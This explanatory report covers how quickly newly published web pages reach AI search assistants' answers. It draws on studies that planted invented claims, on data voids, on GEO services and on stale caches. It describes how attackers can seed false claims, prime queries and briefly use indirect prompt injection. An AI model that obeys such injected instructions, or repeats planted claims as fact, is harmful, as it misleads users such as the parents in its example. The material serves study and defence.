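# How quickly new web pages reach AI answers, and how attackers exploit it

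## The path from a new web page to an AI answer

A search-augmented assistant is an AI system that answers a question by searching the web and writing from the pages it finds. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok all work this way when their search function is on, and so do the AI summaries that Google places above its ordinary results. Search lets a language model answer questions about events after its training, but it also means that a page published on Monday can appear in an answer on Wednesday, stated as fact, before anyone has checked it. How long this takes and who can abuse it depend on a chain of separate systems, several much older than AI assistants.

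### One blog post, step by step

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a parent who asks an assistant whether a fictional supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. Suppose a seller makes up the name and, one Monday morning, publishes a blog post that recommends Ulvexa as a sleep aid for children and describes a made-up trial with 400 children.

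Publishing a page takes minutes, especially on a low-barrier platform, a site where a new account can publish with little or no review. At first, no search engine has a record of the page. The web has no central register of pages, as Google explains in its guide for site owners, so a crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) has to discover new ones. It usually follows a link from a page already on its list, such as the front page of a blog, or reads a sitemap, a list of addresses that the site's owner submits. Google does not download every page it discovers.

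Next, the search engine indexes the page. It analyses the text and title, groups the page with others of similar content, picks one page to represent the group, and stores the result in its index, the database it searches when a query arrives. Google doesn't guarantee that it will index any page. Only indexed pages can appear in Google Search's AI features, according to Google's guide to them. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own search crawlers, OAI-SearchBot and Claude-SearchBot. OpenAI says that a site that blocks OAI-SearchBot won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except as a navigational link.

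On Wednesday a parent asks whether Ulvexa is safe for a six-year-old. The assistant begins retrieval, the selection of pages to give to the model for this question. It writes its own search queries, often several at once (Google calls this "query fan-out"), perhaps one about side effects and another about doses for children. It then works mostly from the top of the search results. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, replayed hundreds of questions about US home internet through the assistants' programming interfaces and found that every page ChatGPT cited was one its own search had retrieved. A page that is not selected at this stage gets no citation, however well written it is. The Ulvexa post is easy to retrieve because no other page contains the word.

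The assistant still needs the page's text. It may download the page on the spot or use a copy the vendor saved earlier. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) served test pages from two servers they ran and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reuse pages fetched for one user to answer another. The model receives a rewritten version of the page, sometimes with parts missing. None of the services could read text that appears only after JavaScript runs, and xAI's read only the first 0.5 megabytes of a page, but the text of a plain blog post gets through in full.

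Guerra and colleagues distinguish four possible results. The assistant may *cite* the page by including both its content and a link, *use* the content without a link, or *list* the link without the content. The page may also be *absent* from the answer. In the example, the assistant cites the seller's blog, so the parent sees a sentence about a successful trial with 400 children, followed by a small link to the blog.

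### Two clocks

Publication-to-answer time is the time from a page going public to its first appearance, as a citation or as content, in an assistant's answer. It is the sum of three waits:

*T* = *D* + *I* + *S*

Here *D* is the time until a crawler finds and downloads the page, *I* is the time from then until a search can return it, and *S* is the time from then until an assistant first selects it for an answer. If the seller posts the page at 9:00 on Monday, the crawler downloads it at 15:00, it enters the index at noon on Tuesday, and the parent gets the answer at 18:00 on Wednesday, then *T* is 6 + 21 + 30 = 57 hours.

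The last wait, *S*, also depends on when someone asks. If no parent asks about Ulvexa until Friday, *S* grows by two days even though every system worked just as fast. Researchers who time planted pages therefore ask the same questions on a schedule, and asking once a day gives a result only to the nearest day. *D* and *I* can be skipped if a user pastes the page's address into the chat, because the assistant may then go straight to the page. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports totals from under an hour to more than five days.

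Persistence is how long a page's content stays in answers after the page is corrected or deleted, regardless of how long it took to get there. If the blog's host deletes the Ulvexa post on Friday, the search index may still have an entry for it, the assistant's vendor may still have a stored copy, and other sites may have repeated the story about the trial. In tests by Chen and colleagues, stored copies alone kept old versions of changed pages in answers for about 30 minutes to a day or more. Estimating how many parents read the false claim requires both the page's arrival time and its persistence, because a page that reaches answers slowly can still do a lot of damage if its content also takes a long time to disappear.

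### Search and training

Pages also reach answers through training. Vendors collect web text with separate crawlers (OpenAI's is GPTBot, Anthropic's is ClaudeBot) and train models on it. The models can then reproduce some of what the text said without searching. This route takes months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) four months later, on 3 September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September. The gap keeps growing while a model stays in service or if its successor has the same cutoff. For example, Anthropic's *Models overview* from November still lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2.

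How quickly a page appears in an answer is therefore evidence of how it got there. If a post from October 2026 appears in an answer by one of these models, it came from either a search or the user's own message.

For older pages, an outside observer often cannot tell whether an answer came from training data or from search. One answer can use both, and Chen and Koudas found that this was common. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand, no page supported the mention. Their study tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on commercial questions, and the share is probably different for other models and topics. The model also included brands from its training in its search queries, which influenced the pages it retrieved. Server logs do not settle the question either, because OpenAI may use a single visit for both search and training if a site allows both of its crawlers. *SMA* (2025) studies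 how to determine, from a system's inputs and outputs alone, whether a piece of content was in the training data, the retrieved material or neither.

Experimenters trace a page's text into AI answers by planting a marker in the page, which is an invented phrase, name or number. A marker works only if nobody has used it before, so Liu and colleagues first asked ten assistants about each invented topic. They accepted a topic only if fewer than 5% of the assistants replied with a specific factual claim, which with ten assistants meant none could. Chen and colleagues put unguessable codes into their pages, so a model that returned one must have received the page's text.

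### The attacker's position

The seller of Ulvexa can do little more than publish on the web. Guerra and colleagues assume an attacker who has no privileged access to the model and cannot tamper with the search engine. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with even less access, who has only ordinary accounts on public platforms. In many laboratory attacks, the attacker can write directly into the collection of documents that the assistant searches, so success rates from those experiments do not carry over to someone who can only publish web pages.

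The attacker chooses the topic, the site and the wording, and can also influence what people ask. The seller might join a parents' forum, say that nothing helped until they tried Ulvexa, and urge the others to look it up. Guerra and colleagues call this priming. A parent who then asks an assistant about Ulvexa feels they are doing independent research, but the seller supplied the key word in the question.

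Choosing wording and sites so that AI answers cite or repeat web content has become an industry, called generative engine optimization (GEO). It grew out of search engine optimization, the older trade of getting pages to rank high in search results, and much of it is ordinary marketing. Consultants often recommend blocks of frequently asked questions, summary boxes and special markup. Chen and Koudas checked this advice against 90 days of AI answers. Pages with a question block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one, but the advantage vanished when they compared pages of the same website, because the websites that assistants cite most also use such blocks most. The link between citations and how well a page matched the questions people ask did hold up: a page whose best paragraph matched better by one standard deviation had 15.5% more citations. A seller who invents a name gets a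 near-perfect match to questions about it without further effort. Google also tells site owners that many GEO "hacks" do not work on its search, though it has an interest in discouraging them.

A hostile page can make false claims, give instructions to the AI system reading it, or do both. The Ulvexa post presents a false claim as evidence. An assistant that repeats the claim has done roughly what its designers intended by finding and summarising a relevant page. Indirect prompt injection is text in a web page written as an instruction to the AI system, such as a passage, perhaps invisible to human visitors, meant to make the assistant favour one product. The assistant errs by obeying text that it should only read. A filter that looks for instructions would miss the Ulvexa post, which contains none. Liu and colleagues left instructions out of their test articles, so their results show what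 claims alone can achieve.

### Data voids

A new page has the best chance of ranking high in search results where it has the least competition. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) coined that term for search topics with little or no reliable material. Their simplest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. A search for it returned mostly pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town in the country. A new page with a little search engine optimization could have reached the first page of results fairly easily.

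Their first version had three types of data void. Golebiewski and boyd (2019), in *Data Voids*, extended the list to five.

Breaking news can create a void within minutes. Hardly anyone searched for the Texas town of Sutherland Springs before 5 November 2017, when news broke of a shooting in a church there. A group of people used Twitter and Reddit to associate the town, and soon the gunman's name, with the left-wing label "Antifa". They influenced the first page of search results before news organisations had published much.

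Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators coin and surround with content before the public hears of them. A well-known example is "crisis actors", used in the conspiracy theory that the victims of mass shootings are performers. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) reprints an account of what happened after the Parkland school shooting. A CNN interviewer asked a student about the theory to let him deny it. Viewers then searched for the phrase and found material that conspiracy theorists had built up over years. Ulvexa is also a strategic new term.

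Some people still search for outdated terms after writers have stopped using them. A new page about such a term has little competition, and it also benefits from a freshness preference, which is a tendency to retrieve, rank or believe newer pages over older ones. Guerra and colleagues used one such term in a test, "heart balm actions", an old name for lawsuits over emotional harm. Their page redefined it as a kind of claim for pregnant women.

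Fragmented concepts arise when two wordings for the same subject return separate sets of pages. In the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different results with different ideological slants. Problematic queries are disturbing or loaded questions that reputable authors seldom address in those words. Searching "Did the Holocaust happen?" used to return pages by Holocaust deniers, at a time when good rebuttals were scarce.

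The types of data void overlap. The 2018 version of *Data Voids* classes "black on white crime", which Dylann Roof typed into Google before he murdered nine churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, as a problematic term, while Guerra and colleagues class it as a strategic new term. The types differ in how long attackers can exploit them. Reporters soon fill a breaking-news void, so an attacker gains only if the false page reaches answers before their reports do, which depends on publication-to-answer time. The seller of Ulvexa has more time, because nobody has a reason to write a rebuttal until people have heard of the product. In an extract that Nieman Lab printed, Golebiewski and boyd judged that search engines can deal with problematic queries and outdated terms much more easily than with strategic new terms or breaking news.

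### Thin sources behind a fluent answer

A parent who types "Ulvexa" into an ordinary search engine sees one blog, perhaps a forum thread, and nothing from a health agency or newspaper, and the lack of results is itself a warning. An assistant turns the same material into a paragraph as fluent as one about paracetamol, and the parent has no way to see that the search found nothing else. Guerra and colleagues argue that this makes data voids more dangerous in assistants than in search engines. The assistant still provides links, but few people follow them. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of cases.

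An assistant could restore the warning by adding that it had found a single, unconfirmed source. To measure how often assistants do this, Guerra and colleagues published 56 invented pages, one for each void, and collected 504 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, 40 (27%) included a hedge or warning. Of those 149 answers, the ones to skeptical questions included a warning most often (18 of 44, or 41%), followed by those to excited questions (14 of 55, or 25%) and neutral questions (8 of 50, or 16%).

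Guerra and colleagues did not test the same voids on people using an ordinary search engine, so it is unclear whether a list of links would have protected these users better. Such lists also had weaknesses. Fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone past the first page of results, and Roof found his material in a plain list of links.

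## Measurements of crawling, indexing and stored copies

A website's owner can measure the first wait, *D*, directly, because the web server logs each download of a page by a crawler or an assistant. The log records the time, the page's address and the name sent by the visiting program. It doesn't record indexing or retrieval, which happen on other companies' machines. It does help with studying persistence, because if an assistant quotes a page and the log shows no visit, the text must have come from a copy that the vendor already held.

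### Test pages on monitored servers

Chen and colleagues relied on that inference in their study of how assistants fetch and reuse pages. They ran their tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026 on their two servers, one behind the delivery network Cloudflare and one connected directly to the internet. The results on reuse were consistent across both servers. Every page had a new address with a tag for the service being tested, so they could match each visit to one question even when the visiting program did not identify itself.

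In the reuse tests, the researchers first gave the service the page's address and asked for one of the codes in it, which made the service download the page. They then changed the page, repaired it or left it alone. After a delay, they asked for a code that the first answer did not contain. If the reply was right and the log recorded no new visit, the service had reused the page rather than repeating its earlier answer.

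Most of the results come from the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs, usually with at least three runs per condition. The models were fairly small or older (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3). That probably matters little here, because a page a vendor fetched for one of its models was also available to its other models.

Every question contained a web address, so the tests skipped discovery and indexing and did not measure how soon an unknown page appears in search results. They do show that little delay remains between publication and answer when a user pastes in a link. In one set of tests, OpenAI's request reached the server about three seconds after the question.

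### How long old versions stay in use

All three vendors' programming interfaces shared pages between customers in every completed trial. The consumer apps varied more. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat shared pages between two separate accounts every time, and Grok did so in two of three runs. Gemini reused a page only for the account that first asked about it, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI downloaded the page again for each question.

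A website can use a setting called Cache-Control to state how long others may reuse a copy of a page. The setting can allow an hour, for example, or forbid keeping a copy ("no-store"). Chen and colleagues served the same page under 19 settings and asked about it again after 2.5 to 80 minutes. OpenAI reused its copy for about 30 minutes and then downloaded the page again, whatever the setting. xAI never downloaded it again during the test. Neither did Anthropic until mid-October. From 17 October, Anthropic downloaded "no-store" pages again for each question but still ignored the other settings.

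To see whether the same thing happens on real websites, the researchers asked each service for the current value of eight public counters, such as the length of a blockchain, every 45 minutes for about three days. Because these counters only rise, the researchers could match each answer to the exact time its value was current and calculate the lag. The table shows these lags beside the results from the test pages.

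| Service | Reuse of a stored test page | Typical lag on public counters | After a broken test page was working again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 30 minutes | About 1 hour | No new visit for about 25 minutes; after that, 70% of answers still gave the old error |
| xAI | A day or more | About 8 hours | Prompt recovery from two types of error, none from "page not found" |
| Anthropic | More than three days | About 11 hours | No new visit in up to 11 hours |
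| Google | None in one small check | Close to zero | Not tested |

The Google row has little data because Google's page-reading tool often failed on the test servers. The two columns for Anthropic don't quite agree. A typical lag of 11 hours suggests that its copies of the counters lasted about a day, so the lifetime of a copy probably varies with the site or type of page. Anthropic's interface reports when it downloaded each page, which allowed a further check on 90 busy homepages. The copy was over an hour old in 65% of its answers and over a week old in 7%.

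OpenAI's service downloaded the new version of a page but still answered from the old one in about 60% of the follow-up questions. Anthropic's never did this, and xAI's did so in only 2% of the follow-ups about repaired pages. OpenAI's outdated answers used about a third less input text than the updated ones, as if the model had not read the new page. Chen and colleagues guess that the service answers from its stored copy and uses the download to refresh that copy for the next question. The counters fit this guess, since questions 45 minutes apart would then produce a lag of roughly an hour, as the researchers observed.

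Services also store failed attempts to open a page. If a newspaper's server is overloaded on the day of a big story when an assistant tries to open an article, the assistant may keep telling people for hours that the article is unavailable, even if the server recovers in ten minutes. Data voids open during breaking news, so the reports that would fill them can be missing when people most need them.

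### Why corrections wait longer than new claims

A page that nobody has asked about has no stored copy. When the first parent asks about Ulvexa, the assistant has to download the seller's post, so stored copies don't slow the attack, but they do slow the retraction. Suppose a parent asks at noon on Friday, and ten minutes later the blog's host replaces the post with a warning. If the blog were treated like the test pages, OpenAI's service could repeat the false version to other parents until about 12:30, or in answer to one more question after that. xAI's could do so until some time on Saturday, and Anthropic's until Monday or later. Repeated questions about a page did not change how long OpenAI and xAI kept it, so a false post would not expire sooner because many parents asked about it.

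Stored copies can delay an attack when the attacker alters a page that assistants have already downloaded. If someone vandalises a wiki article, users whose assistant has an older copy keep getting the clean text for a while. A stored copy can also prolong an attack, because an assistant may download the article in the few minutes before an editor reverts the change and then serve the vandalised text to other users for a day. Chen and colleagues did not stage such a case, but it follows from the sharing and reuse they measured.

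Publishers can do little about old copies. Even Anthropic, which had newly begun to follow the "no-store" instruction against keeping copies, did so inconsistently. For a public counter run by the US standards institute NIST, a page that carries this instruction, most of its answers came from a copy more than ten days old. Publishers can avoid the old copy by posting a correction at a new address, because all three services treated an address with an extra item at the end as a new page, but a search then has to find that address. Readers cannot spot an old copy either, because no service shows its users how old the page behind an answer is. Anthropic's programming interface does give developers the age of a copy and lets them request a fresh one.

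### What operators state about new pages

The main public evidence on discovery and indexing comes from the operators' own statements, most of which are vague. Google says in a help page last updated in December 2025 that crawling takes "a few days to a few weeks" and that repeated requests for the same page do not speed it up. Search Engine Land's *It can take hours to weeks for new content to be indexed* reports an older Google statement with a range that starts at hours rather than days. Both ranges cover every site on the web, from national newspapers to blogs that nobody links to, so they are of little use for predicting when a particular page will be crawled or indexed.

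The frequency of return visits varies even more, from several times a day to once every few months, according to John Mueller of Google, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Recrawls URLs At Different Rates*. Google's crawler may therefore take weeks or months to detect that a site has deleted an old page.

Microsoft's Bing takes part in IndexNow, a protocol that lets a website notify search engines as soon as it adds, changes or deletes a page. Without a notice, crawlers can take days or weeks to discover a change, according to IndexNow's *FAQ*. The website notifies one participating engine, which shares the notice with all the others under the rules in IndexNow's *Documentation*. The FAQ lists Amazon, Bing, Naver, Seznam, Yandex and Yep as participants, but not Google.

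In the formula for publication-to-answer time, IndexNow can shorten *D* but guarantees nothing about *I*. The success code a website gets back means only that the engine received the address. Each engine then applies its own quotas and quality checks before deciding whether to download the page and whether to index it. Bing's *Take control of your SEO game with real-time indexing* adds that search engines generally crawl submitted pages ahead of other known pages. None of these documents gives a typical time for a submitted page.

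Wix, WordPress and Shopify all support IndexNow, some of them through add-ons, so the seller of Ulvexa can notify search engines of a new page as quickly as a health agency can. A host that removes the seller's post can also notify Bing at once, which may get the post out of Bing's index sooner. The assistants' stored copies are a separate problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not listed among the engines that receive these notices. Bing's speed still matters for some assistants, because OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud search the web through Bing, according to Microsoft's *web search*.

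OpenAI publishes no crawl or indexing time for new pages. The only figure in its crawler guide is the roughly 24 hours its search takes to adjust after a site changes its robots.txt, the file that specifies which pages crawlers may visit. Perplexity gives up to 24 hours for the same adjustment, according to Temso's guide to AI crawlers. Both figures measure how quickly permission changes take effect, not how quickly new pages are crawled.

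Whether an assistant can access a new page also depends on how the developer has set it up. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, says that models have live access to the web by default, but developers can limit them to stored and indexed results. AWS's *web search*, by contrast, describes a tool that searches and reads a snapshot of the web held in Amazon's own data centres unless the developer allows live access. A post from this morning could therefore reach an assistant on one platform and not on the other. LLMrefs' *OpenAI is quietly building a hidden cached index for ChatGPT Search*, a vendor's blog post, suggests a test in which the developer has OpenAI's model read a page live, waits a few minutes, turns live access off and asks again. If the model can still read the page, OpenAI has stored it.

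The indexing rate Perplexity advertises doesn't show how quickly a particular new page enters its index. AI News' *perplexity launches search api for developers with internet scale access* reports tens of thousands of index updates per second, for an index of hundreds of billions of pages. The AI Engineer's *How Perplexity Built Their Search Engine* explains that this is the total rate at which new and changed pages enter the index. If 50,000 updates a second were spread evenly over 200 billion pages, each page would be updated about once every 46 days. Perplexity presumably updates news sites far more often than that, and obscure pages less often.

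### Two practitioners' tests of new pages

Search consultants have run tests of their own. Yesilyurt (2025), in *What Happens When You Launch a Website Without Google or Bing?*, bought a new domain, put six AI-written posts on it on 8 July and announced them only through IndexNow. Three days later, no search engine had indexed any of them. On 18 July, Google had three pages, Bing had one or two, and ChatGPT listed three as sources, with the same descriptions that Google showed. Yesilyurt did not check in between, so the first pages took between three and ten days to appear. If anything, the result suggests that AI answers depend on search engines, because ChatGPT listed the pages only once Google and Bing had the site as well, although the post treats the test as evidence that AI answers work independently of them.

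A page added to an existing site was picked up faster. In *Confirmed*, Solis describes adding a page in July 2025 to a site that search engines already knew, and asking ChatGPT and Gemini about it before submitting it to any search engine. Gemini read it straight away, though neither Google nor Bing had indexed it. ChatGPT could not find it. Less than an hour after Solis submitted the page, Google's tool for site owners listed it as indexed, but a few more hours passed before searches returned it. ChatGPT could answer only after that, and it named just one of the four products on the page.

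Solis concluded that ChatGPT was using the short preview text in Google's results. This is plausible because the wording matched and Bing had not yet indexed the page. ChatGPT's own account of where it got the text is much weaker evidence, since models' explanations of their own workings are often wrong.

The more useful result here is the delay between Google reporting a page as indexed and a search finding it, because anyone who stops timing at Google's report will underestimate *I*. But each test was run only once, on one site, in the summer of 2025, and its questions pointed the assistant to the site or page. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's programming interface was opening brand-new pages on Chen and colleagues' servers whenever a question included the address, so ChatGPT's failure to open Solis's page may no longer be typical.

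### Tracking a news event

*How Fast Does AI Learn?*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, measured how quickly news of a real event reached AI answers. The skier Lindsey Vonn tore a knee ligament in a crash at Crans-Montana, Switzerland, on 30 January 2026, a week before the Winter Olympics. Seer Interactive had already been asking seven AI services 11 questions about Vonn. It scored 361 answers from 0 (no sign of the crash) to 3 (accurate details). All 78 answers from before the crash scored 0, which suggests that the scoring did not confuse this injury with Vonn's earlier ones.

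On the day of the crash, Perplexity averaged 2.0, Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews 1.5 each, and Gemini 1.2. A day later, all four scored between 2.6 and 2.9. Claude and Meta AI stayed close to zero throughout the following week, and Meta AI kept describing Vonn as retired.

Seer Interactive attributes the split to web access, but both Claude and Meta AI could search the web when Chen and colleagues tested their apps that autumn. Their zeros may only mean that search was off, or that the models didn't use it, when Seer collected its answers, and they don't measure how fast either service searches. There is little evidence for counting ChatGPT among the fast services, because Seer had only 19 of its answers, and all those from after the crash date from 31 January. There is no data for any service on 2 and 3 February. Seer's page calls the crash a training accident in one place and a race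 accident in another, but its scoring did not depend on which it was.

The bigger limitation is the choice of event. News organisations worldwide reported the crash within hours, on sites that crawlers visit constantly, so the test times a story with many sources. A lone post on a new blob could take much longer. The results also depend heavily on the question. Even after the crash, Perplexity and AI Overviews scored 0 when asked about a recovery routine after knee surgery. The news was in the index, but they answered with older material about Vonn's knee.

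### What server logs leave out

Logs undercount visits because some crawlers don't identify themselves. In Chen and colleagues' tests, xAI's requests carried the names of ordinary browsers and came from 7,774 different addresses, so a site owner searching the log for xAI would find nothing. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accuses Perplexity of using unnamed crawlers to visit sites that had blocked its named ones. The AI Engineer notes that Perplexity also licenses data from other companies' crawlers, whose visits would not appear under its name either. Measuring *D* by waiting for a particular crawler's name to appear in the log can therefore overestimate it.

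The number of visits also does not equal the number of answers, because one download can serve many users and OpenAI's service often downloaded a new version without using it. Citations are also an unreliable sign that a service has read a page. When Chen and colleagues asked xAI's service about public homepages, it cited the page in nearly every answer, but 46% of its answers included a message that it could not read the page.

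The largest gap in server logs is that they don't show why an assistant chose a page. The assistant writes its search queries, receives a list of results and picks an address before it contacts the server, so the log records none of those steps. OpenAI lets developers see every page a model consulted as well as those it cited, which reveals some of the alternatives but not why the model chose one over another. A visit to the Ulvexa post at 18:00 on Wednesday would look the same in the log whether the assistant chose the post because it was new, because it matched the question or because it was the only option. Separating these explanations takes an experiment that changes one factor at a time, for example with two pages that differ only in their date.

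## Field experiments that timed planted pages

In 2026, two research groups each published harmless invented claims on the open web and then asked AI assistants about them. They didn't give the assistants the pages' addresses, so the assistants had to find the pages by searching. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, asked every day starting the day after publication, so their study better measures how long a new page takes to reach an answer. Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, took their results on day 25 and focused on which pages reach answers at all.

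### Twenty-seven articles on nine platforms

Liu and colleagues first surveyed which websites ten assistants cite. Four of the assistants mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) and six the Chinese-language web (Doubao, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). For each assistant, the researchers chose the most-cited site where they could open an ordinary account and post. Some assistants had the same top site, so this gave nine platforms: Medium, YouTube and the Chinese services Baijiahao, CSDN, Douyin, SMZDM, Sohu, WeChat and Zhihu. The results therefore apply to publishers who post on sites that assistants often cite, and a blog picked at random would probably do worse.

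In April 2026 they posted an article on each of three topics to every platform, 27 articles in all. Two topics were invented, an engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol" and an ergonomic keyboard. The third was a real and much-discussed question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The articles credited precise figures, such as a 94.7% reduction in cavitation (the formation of vapour bubbles) in spacecraft fuel tanks, to institutes and reports that do not exist. These names and figures served as markers. ChatGPT drafted the articles, and the researchers edited them to a common pattern with short paragraphs, subheadings, a question-and-answer section, and at least three statistics, quotations or links.

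Every day they asked each assistant five questions on each topic, through the public interfaces that ordinary users see. The questions about the protocol covered what it is, then how people use it, and finally how it compares with other methods.

### Cite rate and marker appearance rate

Liu and colleagues report two measures:

cite rate = answers that link to a planted article ÷ all answers

marker appearance rate = answers whose text contains a marker ÷ all answers

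An answer can count towards either measure alone. Perplexity linked to articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol in 13 answers, but none contained a marker, so users saw a link to a hoax but not the invented figures. Neither measure shows whether a reader would have believed the answer.

Eight of the ten assistants cited the protocol within seven days. The table gives the counts for each. The number of answers in a count shows the day of first citation. Five questions a day make 35 in a week, so a count that covers only 20 answers must start on day 4 if no answers are missing.

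| Assistant | First day with a citation | Answers from that day to day 7 | Answers linking to a planted article | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 1 | 35 | 30 | 23 |
| Grok | 1 | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Google AI | 1 | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| Wenxin | 3 | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 4 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Kimi | 4 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Yuanbao | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
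| Qwen, DeepSeek | None | – | – | – |

These timings match the researchers' own description, in which Doubao cited the protocol on day 1 (the first daily check) and citations by ChatGPT and Wenxin built up over days 3 to 5.

### One set of citations, two very different rates

The cite rate depends on which answers are counted. ChatGPT, for example, linked to a planted article in 7 answers about the protocol. That is 35% of the 20 answers from its first citation onwards, the rate given in the researchers' table of results, but 20% if divided by the 35 questions in a full week.

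The gap is wider for the experiment as a whole. Over the full week, the ten assistants gave 1,004 answers on the three topics, of which 176 (17.5%) linked to a planted article and 75 (7.5%) contained a marker. Counting only from the first citation excludes the answers an assistant gave before it first cited a planted article on the topic, and all answers on that topic from assistants that never cited one. That leaves 375 answers with the same 176 citations, which raises the citation rate to 47%. For the protocol alone, the rates after first citation are 62.9% for links and 32.2% for markers.

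The full-window rate estimates the chance that a question asked in the first week gets an answer with a planted link. The rate after first citation measures how consistently an assistant keeps using a page once it has cited it. This second rate can never be zero, because the count begins with a success, and it can be based on very few answers. Yuanbao's rate of 100% comes from five answers on the last day. The 62.9% figure overstates the success rate of planting a page because it excludes failures before the first citation.

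Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, correctly reported that all four English-web assistants cited the concept within a week, but the headline leaves out how often they did. ChatGPT cited it in about one answer in five.

Liu and colleagues give a confidence interval of 15.3% to 20.0% for the full-window cite rate. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 1,004 answers as independent when they came from the same ten assistants answering the same few questions day after day. The study also covered only three topics, and different topics could have moved the result by much more than two or three points.

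### Opinions, products and ten more inventions

The articles on the other two topics did worse. Only three assistants cited the articles about junior programmers, and after first citation the cite rate was 19% and the marker rate was 4%. Three assistants cited the keyboard articles, with a cite rate of 36% and a marker rate of 5% after first citation. If the 1,004 answers were spread evenly over the topics, the cite rates for the full week were about 38% for the protocol, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the programmers.

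Competition from older pages would explain the weak result for programmers, because much had already been written on that question. It explains the keyboard result less well, because the keyboard was as new to the web as the protocol. The type of question may have made the difference. Liu and colleagues asked what the protocol was, but they asked whether the keyboard suited a purpose, how it compared and whether to buy it, and such questions bring in pages about real keyboards. They say they cannot separate the causes, because the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together. If the type of question does matter, the seller of Ulvexa would do far better with parents who ask about Ulvexa by name than with parents who ask what helps a child sleep.

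To check that the first experiment's results were not a fluke, the researchers invented ten more topics, including a snack shop, a theme park, a television show and a smart door latch. They posted one article on each topic to Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, the three platforms that had worked best, and asked all ten assistants three questions a day for a week. Assistants cited articles on nine of the ten topics, four for the first time on day 1 and the other five on day 2. DeepSeek again cited none.

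Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% linked to a planted article and 28.8% contained a marker. These are full-window rates, so the fair comparison is with the protocol's rate of about 38%. The marker rate was much closer to the cite rate than before, so assistants that linked to these articles usually repeated their claims too. Results varied widely by topic, from 58% of answers for a photography project to none for an aroma storage box. The researchers think the assistants misread the box's name and searched for something else. A made-up name helps an attacker only if the assistant searches for it unchanged.

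### The choice of site and the number of posts

Liu and colleagues compared sites directly by writing a pair of articles about each of five little-visited travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but made conflicting claims, for example that a place was cheap and photogenic or polluted and overpriced. The researchers published one article on a platform that assistants cite often and the other on a platform cited rarely or never. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in an answer first.

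The researchers then added more posts on the losing side until one of them appeared. The best of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts. The worst was a WordPress site the researchers hosted themselves, where 40 posts had produced no citations after a week. Each pair combined a different destination with different platforms, so these results don't show that one post on a popular platform is worth 20 elsewhere.

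Adding posts on a popular platform had a more modest effect. The researchers invented six pieces of equipment for a powered exoskeleton and published between 1 and 20 articles about each on Sohu:

| Articles on Sohu | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, all ten assistants | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |

With twenty times as many articles, there were 5.3 times as many citations. But each column covers a different invention, published at a different time, so some of the increase may come from the topics rather than the number of articles. Each link also counts as a citation, and one answer can contain several, so 128 citations don't necessarily mean that five times as many users would see the claim. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of these articles, however many there were. Google's assistant cited articles only on the topics that had the fewest articles.

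### After deletion

Liu and colleagues kept asking about the first three topics for 15 days and deleted all 27 articles after the questions on day 11. By day 10, Doubao was citing the protocol articles 34 times a day, or almost seven times for each of the five questions. Several websites would have appeared to a user to agree.

Doubao still cited deleted articles on each of days 12 to 15, and several other assistants did so at a low level. The monitoring then stopped, so the citations persisted for at least four days. Citations of the opinion articles, however, had stopped by day 12. The keyboard citations came from Qwen before the deletion and from Doubao and Yuanbao afterwards. Yuanbao had not cited the keyboard articles during the first week.

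The answers do not show whether the deleted articles remained in a search index or in stored copies like those Chen and colleagues found at other vendors.

### A $14 purchase

After surveying 13 companies that sell GEO, the researchers placed a small order to see whether they could buy the method they had tested by hand. They invented a laboratory imaging technique, "PedoSAT", checked that neither assistants nor search engines had any information about it, and approached a vendor as scientists seeking more attention for a publication. The cheapest option cost $14 and targeted one Chinese assistant.

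The vendor confirmed payment at 18:16. By 18:44 it had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, using established accounts that had posted about unrelated businesses. At 19:44, 88 minutes after payment, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated its invented details.

This is the shortest publication-to-answer time in either study, and the main experiment's daily checks would have recorded it only as "day 1". It shows that such a service can work within an hour, but a single purchase on a topic with no competition can't show that it usually does, and the researchers report a citation from only one assistant. The posts were also harder to remove than the researchers' own, because Liu and colleagues did not control the accounts and could only ask the vendor and the platforms to delete the posts.

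### Fifty-six data voids with one page each

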